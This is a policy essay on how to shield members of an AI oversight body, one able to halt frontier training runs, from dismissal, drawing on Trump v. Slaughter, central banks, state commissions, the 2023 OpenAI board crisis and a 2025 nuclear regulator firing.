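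Trump probably didn't need to fire anyone to control the FTC. He had already nominated a replacement for the chair who resigned, and Senate confirmation would have given Republicans a 3–2 majority. The dismissals mainly removed the opposition. Losing dissenters would matter more on a halting body, where one or two could warn the public about a dangerous project or, if approval requires a supermajority, block it.

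### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), written for legislators three days after the ruling, reviews the remaining options, all of which can make an agency slower.

The Senate still has to approve new members, so a president who fires a member for voting to halt development can't immediately install an ally. Senators could refuse to confirm anyone until the president chose someone acceptable. But filling a seat can take months, as it did at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025, and the body lacks the fired member's vote until then.

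A quorum rule stops a body from acting with too few members. It causes no delay while the seats are full, but vacancies can leave the body unable to act. If developers need the body's approval to train, the rule discourages dismissals, because firing too many members would also stop the training. If the body instead has to vote for each halt, firing three of five members would be enough to prevent any halt.

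A supermajority requirement can force the president's party to win over at least one opponent. If a five-member body allows at most three members from one party and needs four votes to act, the president's party can't act alone. Firing the two opponents wouldn't change this, provided the law requires four votes rather than four fifths of the remaining members.

Requiring four of five members to vote for a halt delays halts and can prevent justified ones. If each member has a 70 per cent chance of recognising danger, this rule stops only 53 per cent of dangerous projects, compared with 84 per cent if three votes are enough. Requiring four votes to let work continue would stop 97 per cent of dangerous projects, but it would also stop 47 per cent of safe ones if each member has a 30 per cent chance of mistaking a safe project for a dangerous one.

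Congress can also set procedures, such as requiring an agency to publish evidence or hear objections before it acts. Normal federal rule-making takes months or years, which is too slow for an emergency. It makes more sense to let the body halt development first and to require published reasons before anyone lifts the halt, which might delay lifting it by a few days.

Rules about how to dismiss someone give weaker protection. US law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before firing an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency. Trump fired more than a dozen in January 2025 without doing so. A judge later ruled the firings unlawful but didn't give them their jobs back.

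Congress could pass a bill to take back powers it regrets delegating, but the president would probably veto it. One way to address Gorsuch's concern about this is to give a halting body's powers an expiry date, so that they lapse unless Congress renews them. But the body could then disappear because of an unrelated fight in Congress.

Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss the members of an AI commission only for cause. He admits that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it could still be important. A president would find it hardest to keep when members most needed the protection. It also wouldn't bind the next president, who could take office before most members' terms ended. Still, the promise wouldn't slow the commission down, and breaking it during a dispute over a training run would at least embarrass the president.

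### Central banks, states and treaties

Stronger protection is available outside the US federal government. The six members of the European Central Bank (ECB)'s Executive Board serve eight years and can't be reappointed, so they have no reason to please governments in the hope of a second term. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them, at the bank's request. In 2019 the court overturned Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor, who sat on the ECB's main decision-making council, because Latvia hadn't provided enough evidence of corruption.

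An eight-year term is a long time in AI, since a member appointed in December 2018 would have joined before OpenAI released GPT-2 and would only now be leaving. A single term of five or six years seems a better compromise. Anthropic's trustees face reappointment every year, which is very often for people who may have to oppose the company.

*Slaughter* concerns the president's power to remove officials, so it doesn't stop American states from protecting members of their own boards. California's governor appoints the five members of its Public Utilities Commission for six years, but only the legislature can remove them, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption, by a two-thirds vote in each house. A California AI body could have the same rule, and it would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. The main threat to it would be a federal law overriding state rules on AI.

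A treaty can also prevent any one president from dismissing members, but a large contributor can still get them removed by threatening to withhold money. José Bustani ran the international agency that inspects chemical weapons sites, and in 2000 its member countries unanimously gave him a second term. The United States later wanted him out and threatened to withhold its contributions. In April 2002 the member countries dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he had already been replaced.

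### How OpenAI's directors lost their seats

A company can promise its overseers any tenure, because the constitutional limits on Congress don't apply to private contracts. But courts usually make a company that breaks such a contract pay damages rather than keep the person on, and a frontier developer can afford the damages. OpenAI already has to notify California's attorney general before it materially changes its safety committee's authority. Extending that requirement to dismissals would make it harder to remove a member quietly.

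In November 2023, only the board of OpenAI's nonprofit could remove a director, which gave the directors better legal protection than any contract could. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave staff and investors almost no details.

Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and to any colleagues who wanted to follow. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many also stood to lose money if a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, didn't happen. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, also signed the letter.

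By late Tuesday OpenAI's board had agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left, and only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. They gave way because the company they controlled would have been nearly worthless without its staff, not because anyone had used a legal power to dismiss them.

A government body would be less exposed to this kind of pressure. If it halted a training run at OpenAI under a law that covered every American developer, the staff couldn't escape the order by moving to Microsoft. A committee that oversees only one company doesn't have this advantage, so it has a reason to explain a halt immediately and in detail, so that the staff don't hear only management's side.

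### Legal tenure or public cost

The alternative to legal protection is to make dismissals draw so much public criticism that leaders avoid them. The firing of Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is discouraging for both approaches. Trump had appointed him in 2020, according to NOTUS, and his latest term ran until 2029. The law allowed dismissal only for cause. On 13 June 2025 Hanson got an email saying that his position was "terminated effective immediately", with no reason given, as Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reported. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

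The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more reactors, warned that arbitrary dismissals could delay them. The president shared its aim, but the criticism made no difference, though a press release puts little pressure on a president. Hanson was the first commissioner fired since the agency began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, so something had restrained earlier presidents for fifty years.

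Gorsuch noted that the statute establishing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, never explicitly protected its members from dismissal, yet they had generally been independent in practice. This suggests that their independence rested largely on custom rather than law. But many people assumed the members had legal protection anyway, so the example doesn't clearly show how independent members would be without it.

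In 1992 the economist Alex Cukierman and two colleagues compared the laws protecting central banks in about 70 countries with how often their governors were replaced. In rich countries, inflation was lower where central banks had more legal independence. In developing countries the law made little difference, but inflation was higher where governors were replaced more often. Legal protection from dismissal seems to help mainly where leaders already tend to obey the law, though high inflation may also cause governments to replace governors.

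State utility commissions would be a closer comparison for an AI body, because they regularly anger rich companies and governors. Some states let the governor dismiss members freely and others don't. Researchers could compare how often members in each group vote against the governor's known wishes, and how many lose their jobs within a year of doing so. If unprotected members voted against the governor just as often, people drafting an AI law should focus less on tenure and more on making every dismissal public and politically damaging.

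The next US president will be free to fire most commissioners from the other party, and leaving them in place would be a sign that custom or the risk of public backlash still matters. Cook's case could also show what protects members. The law will have protected her if Trump fires her after a hearing and the courts reinstate her, but if he drops the attempt because investors start selling US government bonds, it will have been the threat to the economy.
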